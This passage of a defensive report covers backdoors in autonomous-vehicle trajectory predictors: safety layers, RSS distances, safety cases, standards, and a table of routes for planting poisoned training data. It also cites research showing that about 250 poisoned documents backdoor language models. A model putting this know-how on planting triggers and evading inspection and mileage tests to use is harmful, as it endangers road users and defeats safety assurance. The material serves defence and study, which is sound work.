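The method works for any predictor, including a backdoored one, provided that the new scene is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the scenes are equally likely to have occurred in any order. An attacker who performs a trigger manoeuvre can break this condition, because the attacker chose the scene deliberately and the recorded scenes probably contain few or no triggers. The 90% coverage is also an average over all scenes. If the trigger appears in one scene in 10,000 and the region misses the actual trajectory every time, average coverage falls only from 90% to 89.99%.

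Ordinary driving can break the guarantee too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular problem in which new error bounds change how the ego vehicle drives, pedestrians and other drivers react differently, and the old errors no longer represent the traffic. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) handles this by collecting new data under the updated controller and recalibrating until the results settle. A trigger that an attacker saves for later would not appear in that data either.

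*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction, which allows for differences between calibration data and later traffic. Robust methods need a limit on how large this difference can be, and allowing for a larger one widens the prediction regions, which makes the car more cautious. If the calibration data contains no triggered scenes and the attacker produces only triggered scenes, the difference is as large as possible, and the calibration errors alone give no useful bound on the prediction error.

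### Every position another car could reach

A separate safety layer can ignore the learned forecast. It computes every position another car could reach, rather than where that car will probably go, and checks that the ego vehicle's path avoids them all. The calculation uses the other car's measured position and speed and an assumed limit on its acceleration, so a backdoor in the predictor does not affect it.

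Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, used these *reachable sets* to check driving decisions proposed by a language model. They assumed a maximum acceleration of 12 metres per second squared for other vehicles. If the same limit applies to braking, a car now travelling at 10 metres per second could be anywhere in these ranges:

| Time from now (s) | Shortest distance travelled (m) | Longest distance travelled (m) |
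|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.2 | 16.0 |
| 1.6 | 4.2 | 31.4 |

After 1.6 seconds the range is 27 metres long, not counting sideways movement. In their highway simulation, Lin and colleagues looked 1.6 seconds ahead with reachable sets but 3 seconds with most-likely paths, presumably because the sets soon fill the road.

*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes everywhere a car could go, then removes movements that break traffic rules, such as overtaking at a no-passing sign. The smaller set of reachable positions leaves the ego vehicle more room, but it no longer covers drivers who break those rules, including an attacker, who has no reason to follow them.

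Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested a layer of this kind in urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The layer allows for any behaviour by other road users that traffic rules permit. The ego vehicle followed only safe paths, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. This is encouraging for defence against backdoors, because a planner without information about traffic is about as badly informed as one given false forecasts.

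### Keeping an escape route

Rejecting a dangerous path is useful only if the car has a safe alternative. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a method that always keeps one ready. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fallback, usually a way to stop. At each planning step, it looks for a new path that also leaves a safe fallback for the next step. If it finds none, it follows the fallback from the previous step.

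*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same principle to hidden road users. The car follows a "hopeful" plan only if it has a fallback that would avoid every position other road users could reach. This guarantees safety only if the car starts in a safe state and the set of reachable positions is complete. In practice, the researchers use traffic rules to limit the set, so an illegal manoeuvre could break the guarantee.

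If the fallback is a gentle stop, the safety layer will reject more paths that would have been fine. From 15 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and 56 metres, while braking at 6 takes 2.5 seconds and 19 metres. With the gentle stop, the layer therefore has to rule out collisions for three times as long, and the reachable sets keep growing during that time.

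*AutoAgent0* (2026) checks recovery manoeuvres before the car starts them and monitors them while they run. If no path passes the check, the car brakes as a last resort, but this braking does not carry the same assurance as a verified path.

### A safe distance that needs no forecast

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the full reachable set with simple rules that software can check quickly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front.

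The rule assumes a bad case. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The follower speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as it can guarantee. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ the response time, $a$ the follower's maximum acceleration, $b_{\min}$ its guaranteed braking and $b_{\max}$ the leader's maximum braking. The minimum distance is

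$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second. The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and guarantees braking at 4. The leader can brake at up to 8. Then

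$$d_{\min}=7.5+0.25+\frac{16^2}{8}-\frac{15^2}{16}=7.5+0.25+32-14.06\approx 25.7\ \text{m}$$

If the gap falls below this distance, the follower has to start braking within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that does this will never hit the leader, provided the leader does not reverse or brake harder than assumed.

The assumed braking rates make a large difference:

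| Leader's maximum braking (m/s²) | Follower's guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 28.5 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 39.8 |

If the follower keeps a distance of 25.7 metres and the leader brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, the follower hits the leader at 4.7 metres per second (17 km/h). Assuming that the leader can brake without limit would prevent this, but the follower would have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

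*ScenePilot* (2026) notes that RSS distances are deliberately conservative, and that a car can sometimes avoid a crash by braking and steering together when braking alone would fail. An RSS violation therefore does not mean a collision is inevitable.

The rule protects well against a hidden cut-in. In the earlier example, another car entered the ego vehicle's lane 12 metres ahead, travelling at 10 metres per second while the ego vehicle travelled at 15 metres per second. With the values used here, the rule requires a gap of 33.5 metres, so the ego vehicle must brake within half a second even if a backdoored predictor forecasts that the other car will move away. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for that half second, it then needs to brake at only 1.3 metres per second squared.

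But if the other driver cuts in and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs almost 36 metres to stop and has about 18. RSS forbids reckless cut-ins, so the other driver would be responsible for this crash under its rules. RSS aims to ensure that the autonomous vehicle never causes an accident, since no car can guarantee that others won't hit it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, likewise describes a guarantee that depends on assumptions. An attacker who is willing to crash can break those assumptions with or without a backdoor.

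### Needless braking and missing objects

A safety layer that keeps the ego vehicle from driving into things offers little protection against a false forecast that makes it stop. Under RSS, the car behind is responsible for keeping its distance, but in the rear-end example the human driver followed too closely and hit the ego vehicle.

The layer could also limit unnecessary braking. *SanDRA* includes a German traffic rule against braking abruptly without reason, and counts a fail-safe manoeuvre as a valid reason. If the layer has verified that the car can safely continue, it could similarly soften the planner's emergency stop. This would help if the planner was braking for a falsely predicted cut-in, but would be dangerous if it was braking for a child whom the layer's sensors had missed.

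The two aims can also conflict. In one scenario that Lin and colleagues studied, the ego vehicle approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second. Slowing down in its lane would have kept it clear of every position the other vehicles could reach. But it was going too fast to keep the legal safe distance without braking abruptly, so no proposed action satisfied all the rules, and the system stopped the car.

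The layer can also fail if an object is missing from its input. Shuai and colleagues erased a rider from a model's internal forecast, and a layer that used the same forecast would miss the rider too. Models without backdoors also miss objects. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined predicted paths that led to collisions on nuScenes. SparseDrive had failed to detect the object it would hit in 13.0% of these cases, and VAD in 20.7%.

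Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, therefore gave their safety layer its own detector, a conventional program that groups lidar points into obstacles. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y\ge kx+b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. From this bound, the researchers derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned model misses an obstacle that the lidar program detects, the layer brakes.

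An earlier version of the system stopped for any missed obstacle in view, even one beside the road. The new version takes lane positions from the learned model. It brakes for obstacles in the ego vehicle's lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety check can use lane positions from lane detection and keep its original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. The guarantee would not hold if the check used the output of an earlier stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both the model and its safety check. The guarantee also does not cover cases where lane detection and obstacle detection fail together.

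If the two outputs fail independently, each in one scene in a thousand, both fail in one scene in a million. A backdoor could make them fail together whenever the trigger appears. In the researchers' driving simulator, both outputs came from one end-to-end network, so the same poisoned training data could affect both. A backdoor that shifts every lane sideways, like those already planted in lane detectors, could make an obstacle straight ahead appear to be in the next lane, and the safety layer would then only release the throttle.

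The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It still holds if an obstacle is moving away, but Bansal and colleagues leave crossing and adversarial road users as an open problem. This gap is serious because a moving vehicle carries the trigger in both main attacks on trajectory predictors.

### Safety gained and progress lost

Recent experiments show that a checking layer can correct very bad driving, although none of them used a backdoored model. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter that changes steering or speed commands that would bring the car too close to the road boundary. The filter was paired with a deliberately undertrained driving model. In four simulated scenarios, the model alone averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per 30-second run, and with the filter it had none. With a correct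 map, such a filter could also prevent crashes like those in the passing-cars attack, where planted left turns drove simulated cars into the roadside.

Results in traffic are less complete. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a layer to the VAD planner that checks candidate paths for overlap with other objects and rewards progress along the route. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, and the average share of the route completed rose by 15.8 percentage points. Because the car drove further, collisions per kilometre fell more sharply, from 8.19 to 5.62. The same settings also reduced collisions for two other planners.

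A test on 36 of the routes removed each of the layer's two parts in turn. With the full layer, the car had 10 collisions. Without the overlap check, it had 17 over almost the same distance. Without the reward for progress, it had only 2, but it covered much less distance, about 2.5 kilometres in total. Counting collisions alone would make this overcautious version look best.

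## Safety cases, standards and law

A developer can't prove that a predictor has no backdoor, but it may be able to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers present such an argument as a *safety case*, which states a claim about a system in a particular use, the reasons for believing it and the evidence for each reason. New UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to write one. How thoroughly the safety case must address poisoned training data is mostly a matter of interpretation.

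### An example safety case

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in one city at up to 50 km/h and buys some of its training recordings. It wants to claim that hidden triggers in its trajectory predictor do not make the service more dangerous than human driving. It could build the argument in five steps.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data and models | Every scene has a known source and nobody has changed it since recording | Digital signatures, access records, no downloaded weights | Someone staged the scene, or altered it before signing |
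| Inspection | Fewer than 1% of scenes are poisoned | No poisoned scene among 459 random ones | Inspectors do not recognise a poisoned scene |
| Testing | No harmless manoeuvre nearby causes a large false forecast | A trigger search on the exact model in the car | The trigger lies outside the search |
| Containment | A false forecast cannot make the car hit something ahead | A safety layer with its own sensors | The car brakes needlessly and another car hits it |
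| Monitoring | The company would notice an activation and withdraw the model | Fleet logs and a rehearsed shutdown | The first activation causes the crash |

Inspection is the weakest step because inspectors may miss poisoned scenes. If they recognise only one in five, checking 459 scenes establishes only that the poisoning rate is below 5%, and the published attacks worked at 5%.

Containment is incomplete too, because it does little against needless braking. If the company limits such braking, it also has to show that the limit doesn't cause other crashes.

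The steps in the table also can't be assumed to fail independently, because an attacker who knows how inspection and testing work can design a backdoor that evades both. If each missed half of all backdoors independently, only a quarter would get past both, but the second check adds nothing against a backdoor designed to evade both. The safety argument should therefore rely most on containment, which can work even if no one recognises the backdoor.

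If the company withdraws the model, it may not be able to return safely to the previous version, which may have been trained on the same recordings and contain the same backdoor. The company therefore needs a fallback model trained without the suspect data, or it has to stop the fleet.

For the first step, the recording car can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and sign it with a secret key. If a supplier later moves even one point in the recording, the hash no longer matches. But the signature only shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. It doesn't cover the software that later turns the raw recording into tracks, so the company should do this conversion itself or repeat it on a sample.

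The European standards body ETSI covers cryptographic methods and the analysis of datasets and models in its report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security*. Even when good records fail to prevent poisoning, a company can use them to find which models were trained on a dishonest supplier's data and retrain those models without it.

### Who could plant a backdoor

Automotive security engineers rate an attack by how feasible it is and, separately, by how much damage it could do, including harm to people. The main standard for this work, ISO/SAE 21434, offers a method for rating feasibility that considers the time the attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the target and how long the attacker has access.

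Every route below could lead to a fatal collision, so the last column rates each one by how many vehicles a backdoor could reach. The ratings are rough judgements based on the experiments described earlier.

| Route | Access needed | Skill | Effort | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged traffic near a recording fleet | Public roads | Low | Very high at a 5% poisoning rate | One company's fleet |
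| Labelling or data contractor | Permission to edit tracks | Moderate | Moderate, since a script can alter thousands of scenes | Every customer that uses the data |
| Public dataset | Control of the original release or the download site | Moderate | Moderate | Everyone who trains on it |
| Downloaded weights | A model that others adopt | High | Moderate | Everyone who builds on it |
| Insider | Write access to data or training code | Moderate | Low | One company's fleet |

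**Fleet data.** An attacker could stage both the trigger and the false response with real cars, by having one car brake behind another and the car in front stop too. The recording would be genuine, so neither checking its signature nor comparing it with camera images would reveal the attack. Staging 1,609 scenes, or 5% of nuScenes, would take about 134 hours of driving at one scene every five minutes. The fleet would also have to record those scenes and select them for training. Neither of the two main driving studies tested this route. If a fleet's cars jointly train a shared model, an attacker who controls a few of them has another way to insert a backdoor.

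Trajectory prediction needs no hand-made labels, but outside contractors may still correct the detected objects and join them into tracks. A contractor with that access can both insert the trigger and change the future path that the model learns to predict. Repeating part of the track conversion, as in the example safety case, could expose the tampering.

A published hash shows that a downloaded copy of a public dataset matches the original release, but the original may contain poisoned scenes. The standard licences for nuScenes and Argoverse exclude commercial use, so a poisoned release would mainly threaten research groups and companies that later build on their models.

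Whoever trained a downloaded model controlled its entire training process, so they could poison as much of the data as they wanted. A backdoor planted this way is also the hardest to detect or remove.

An employee may be able to alter both the training data and the reference copy that inspectors use to check it. A company can make this harder by giving nobody write access to both.

After planting the backdoor, the attacker may need only a car and knowledge of the manoeuvre to trigger it. But someone who only wants to make one robotaxi brake hard can do so more simply by pulling out in front of it. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants to cause many incidents in different places, or to appear uninvolved in them.

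Risk also depends on how likely someone is to attempt an attack. All the attacks described so far were research experiments, mostly on recorded data or in simulators, so they provide no incident rate. Industry slides in GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) list data poisoning among the new ways to attack vehicles that use AI, which is evidence that the industry is aware of the threat but not of how common it is.

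### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

A poisoning rate of 5% means altering about 1,609 of the 32,186 training instances in nuScenes, or about 10,300 of the 206,000 training sequences in Argoverse. For a company with 100 million scenes, it would mean altering five million. Few outsiders could alter that many, so a dataset's size might seem to protect it.

Research on language models gives a reason to doubt this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the backdoor worked even when poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of the training data. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The planted behaviour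 in the main experiments was simple, however, since the trigger phrase only had to make the model produce gibberish.

The two main driving studies can't show whether this holds for trajectory prediction. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues poisoned 5% to 50% of Argoverse, and Messaoud and colleagues tested several shares of nuScenes. Each dataset's size was fixed, so the number of poisoned scenes rose with the share. Researchers could separate the two by keeping 1,609 poisoned scenes and increasing the total from 32,186 to 206,000, which would lower the share from 5% to 0.8%.

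The likely answer depends on how often the trigger occurs in ordinary traffic. The earlier formula for $s$, the share of trigger scenes that carry the planted response, also works with counts. With $m$ poisoned scenes, $N$ clean ones and $c$ again the share of clean scenes that contain the trigger by chance, it becomes

$$s=\frac{m}{m+cN}$$

If the trigger never occurs by chance, $s$ is 1 regardless of dataset size. The language-model experiments came close to this case, because ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase. Ordinary traffic does contain braking cars, so the number of clean examples that contradict the backdoor grows with the dataset. The table gives $s$ for 100 million clean scenes.

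| Trigger occurs by chance in | Clean scenes with the trigger | 250 poisoned scenes | 10,300 poisoned scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scene in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1 scene in 100,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 91% |
| 1 scene in 10 million | 10 | 96% | 99.9% |

A few hundred scenes would therefore probably be too few for a common manoeuvre but might be enough for a rare one. A high value of $s$ doesn't guarantee success, because the network also needs enough examples to learn what the trigger looks like and how to respond. The number of examples needed for a manoeuvre is an open question.

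Until someone answers that question, a safety case shouldn't rely only on the share of the data that is poisoned. In a dataset of 100 million scenes, a rule that no supplier may provide more than 1% of the data would still let one supplier provide a million scenes. Random inspection is also impractical at that size, because inspectors would have to look at about 1.8 million scenes to have a 99% chance of picking at least one of 250 poisoned ones.

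### The limits of test mileage

Developers often cite the distance their cars have driven as evidence of safety. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance once in 10 million kilometres, on average. The probability of meeting it at least once in a test of one million kilometres is

$$1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%$$

A 95% chance would require about 30 million kilometres. Even then, the test reveals the backdoor only if the car visibly reacts and someone investigates why.

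Mileage cannot rule out a backdoor because it measures how often something happens in ordinary traffic, while an attacker can produce the trigger at will. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative level of acceptable risk. To support that figure with 95% confidence from driving alone, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. A backdoored fleet could also pass this test if nobody used the trigger during those hours.

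Tests of set scenarios have the same blind spot. Under the same regulation, a car with fastened occupants must avoid hitting another vehicle that cuts in, provided that the time to collision is above a limit. With $v$ as the closing speed in metres per second, the values in the regulation correspond to

$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.25\ \text{seconds}$$

In the earlier example, a car cut in 12 metres ahead while the gap was closing at 5 metres per second. The time to collision was 2.4 seconds, above the limit of 0.67 seconds, so the ego vehicle would have to avoid the crash. A backdoored car could avoid the crash in every official test and still fail on the road when another vehicle performs the trigger.

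The regulation also requires manufacturers to generate further scenarios covering reasonably foreseeable critical situations. A manufacturer or approval authority could use this requirement to justify a search for trigger manoeuvres, but it doesn't clearly require one.

Mileage is more useful after release. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day covers 10 million kilometres in 50 days, so it would meet the example trigger about seven times a year. A single report of hard braking would probably look like an ordinary error, but the company could find the cause by comparing unexplained braking across the fleet and looking for a shared pattern in the surrounding traffic.

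### What the standards require

Five documents cover most of the steps in the example safety case. They often address subjects broader than poisoned data, so the last column gives inferences.

| Document | Explicit subject | Inference for poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functions that work as designed but perform inadequately, including foreseeable misuse | Its methods for finding unknown dangerous scenarios could help in a trigger search |
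| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for AI in vehicles, with analysis and checks of datasets | The analysis should include deliberate changes to the data |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity risk management from concept to decommissioning | The threat analysis should include training data and tools |
| UL 4600 | A complete safety case for an autonomous product | The case should address hidden triggers |
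| UN Regulation No. 155 | An audited system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from suppliers | Data and labelling companies count as suppliers |

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. A developer that relied on it alone could attribute false forecasts to ordinary performance limits and never check whether a backdoor had caused them.

Among safety documents, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closest to addressing backdoored predictors. It covers unwanted behaviour that results from inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. A backdoored predictor's output is inadequate whatever the cause, so the document arguably applies. According to ISO, it also covers safety analysis, verification and maintenance of datasets, confidence in development tools, and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument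 after release.

ISO/PAS 8800 is linked less directly to deliberate attacks. None of the related publications listed in its introduction is a cybersecurity standard. But it adapts ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general framework for safe AI, and *Use of Vehicle Cyber Engineering (VCE) testbeds to develop AI Safety enhancements* (Zachos and Seifert, 2025) notes that resilience to malicious input is one of that framework's six desirable properties. ISO/PAS 8800 also explains that detailed requirements aren't possible for such varied and fast-changing technology, so two developers could both follow it and give poisoning very different amounts of attention.

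ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to the electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced vehicles. It covers their development, so a threat analysis can reasonably start with the training data. The standard leaves the choice of technology to the developer. Wooderson (2025) reports in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* that the standard's working group was preparing guidance on assurance levels, attack feasibility and security testing, with the first document due in early 2026.

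UL 4600, an American standard, requires developers to support their safety claims with argument and evidence, including claims about machine learning. It does not set a minimum level of driving performance, so how well it protects against backdoors depends on whether an assessor asks about them.

UN Regulation No. 155, unlike the other four, is law where governments apply it, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must show how they identify and manage cyber risks, handle dependencies on suppliers, and detect and respond to attacks. The regulation's list of threats is organised around servers, communications, software updates and vehicle data or code. This list clearly covers an attack on a training server, but a labelling company that quietly edits tracks falls only under the general duty to manage supplier risks.

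The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, is much more explicit. It covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pre-trained components. But it concerns high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which leaves most requirements for vehicles to vehicle approval rules. A carmaker could adopt the standard voluntarily, but it would not automatically become a condition of approval.

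Poisoning is a security problem that affects safety, so a developer's safety and security teams can both miss it. The safety team may assume that nobody has tampered with the data, and the security team may protect the servers without examining the scenes stored on them. The developer can avoid this by making one person responsible for the whole safety case.

### Approval rules in December 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, monitor vehicles after release and store safety-related data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also document a safety case, according to the *ADS* page (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

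The forum adopted matching rules under two treaties. Countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 agreement but not under the 1998 agreement, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement. That agreement requires each country to put the rules into effect through its own procedures, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

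UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving governments six months to object. The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the process to take about a month.

The new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach is better suited to dealing with backdoors, which fixed tests are likely to miss, but it puts a heavy burden on the assessors. An earlier proposal to the forum, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop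 AI.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new rules as consistent with UN Regulations No. 155, on cybersecurity, and No. 156, on software updates. A UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats every retrained model as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again. An inspection of last year's training data therefore can't support this year's model if the company has added recordings since. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The group could use them to add an explicit duty on training data.

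The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk and to report on its performance in use. They define malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design. A response planted through a backdoor fits that definition, although the definitions do not mention poisoning.

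*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment made in March, strengthens the case for checking data suppliers. Manufacturers must extend their safety management through arrangements with any organisation involved in developing the system, including contractors and service providers where relevant. This appears to cover labelling companies.

Under its small-series scheme, the EU limits each approved vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. An amendment made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking, where the car moves at no more than 30 km/h. Members of the European Parliament have backed a draft under which EU countries would recognise each other's permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reported that the full Parliament was due to vote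 in December 2026.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026. A backdoor that makes a car brake without cause would presumably breach the safety standard, but the Act sets no test for poisoned data.

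In June 2026, China was preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 systems, which can ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within their operating area. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards build on the UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), published the same day by the state-run site China.org.cn, reports that the standards had been drafted and were going through approval. The additions it describes are clearer safety baselines, user training and standard test scenarios, none of which directly concerns the origin of training data.

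In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves an automated driving system before sale. NHTSA can demand a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, and a confirmed backdoor would very likely count as one. On 31 July 2026, the federal government requested comments on topics for new guidance, including safety cases, safety management and advanced testing. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Guidance would not be binding in the way a regulation is.

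A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars the sale of connected passenger vehicles with automated driving software supplied by companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. As issued, it applies from model year 2027. It exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own private use.

The rule may keep out some suppliers that the US government distrusts, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect training data. An American company could comply and still train its predictor on recordings that a contractor or employee had poisoned.
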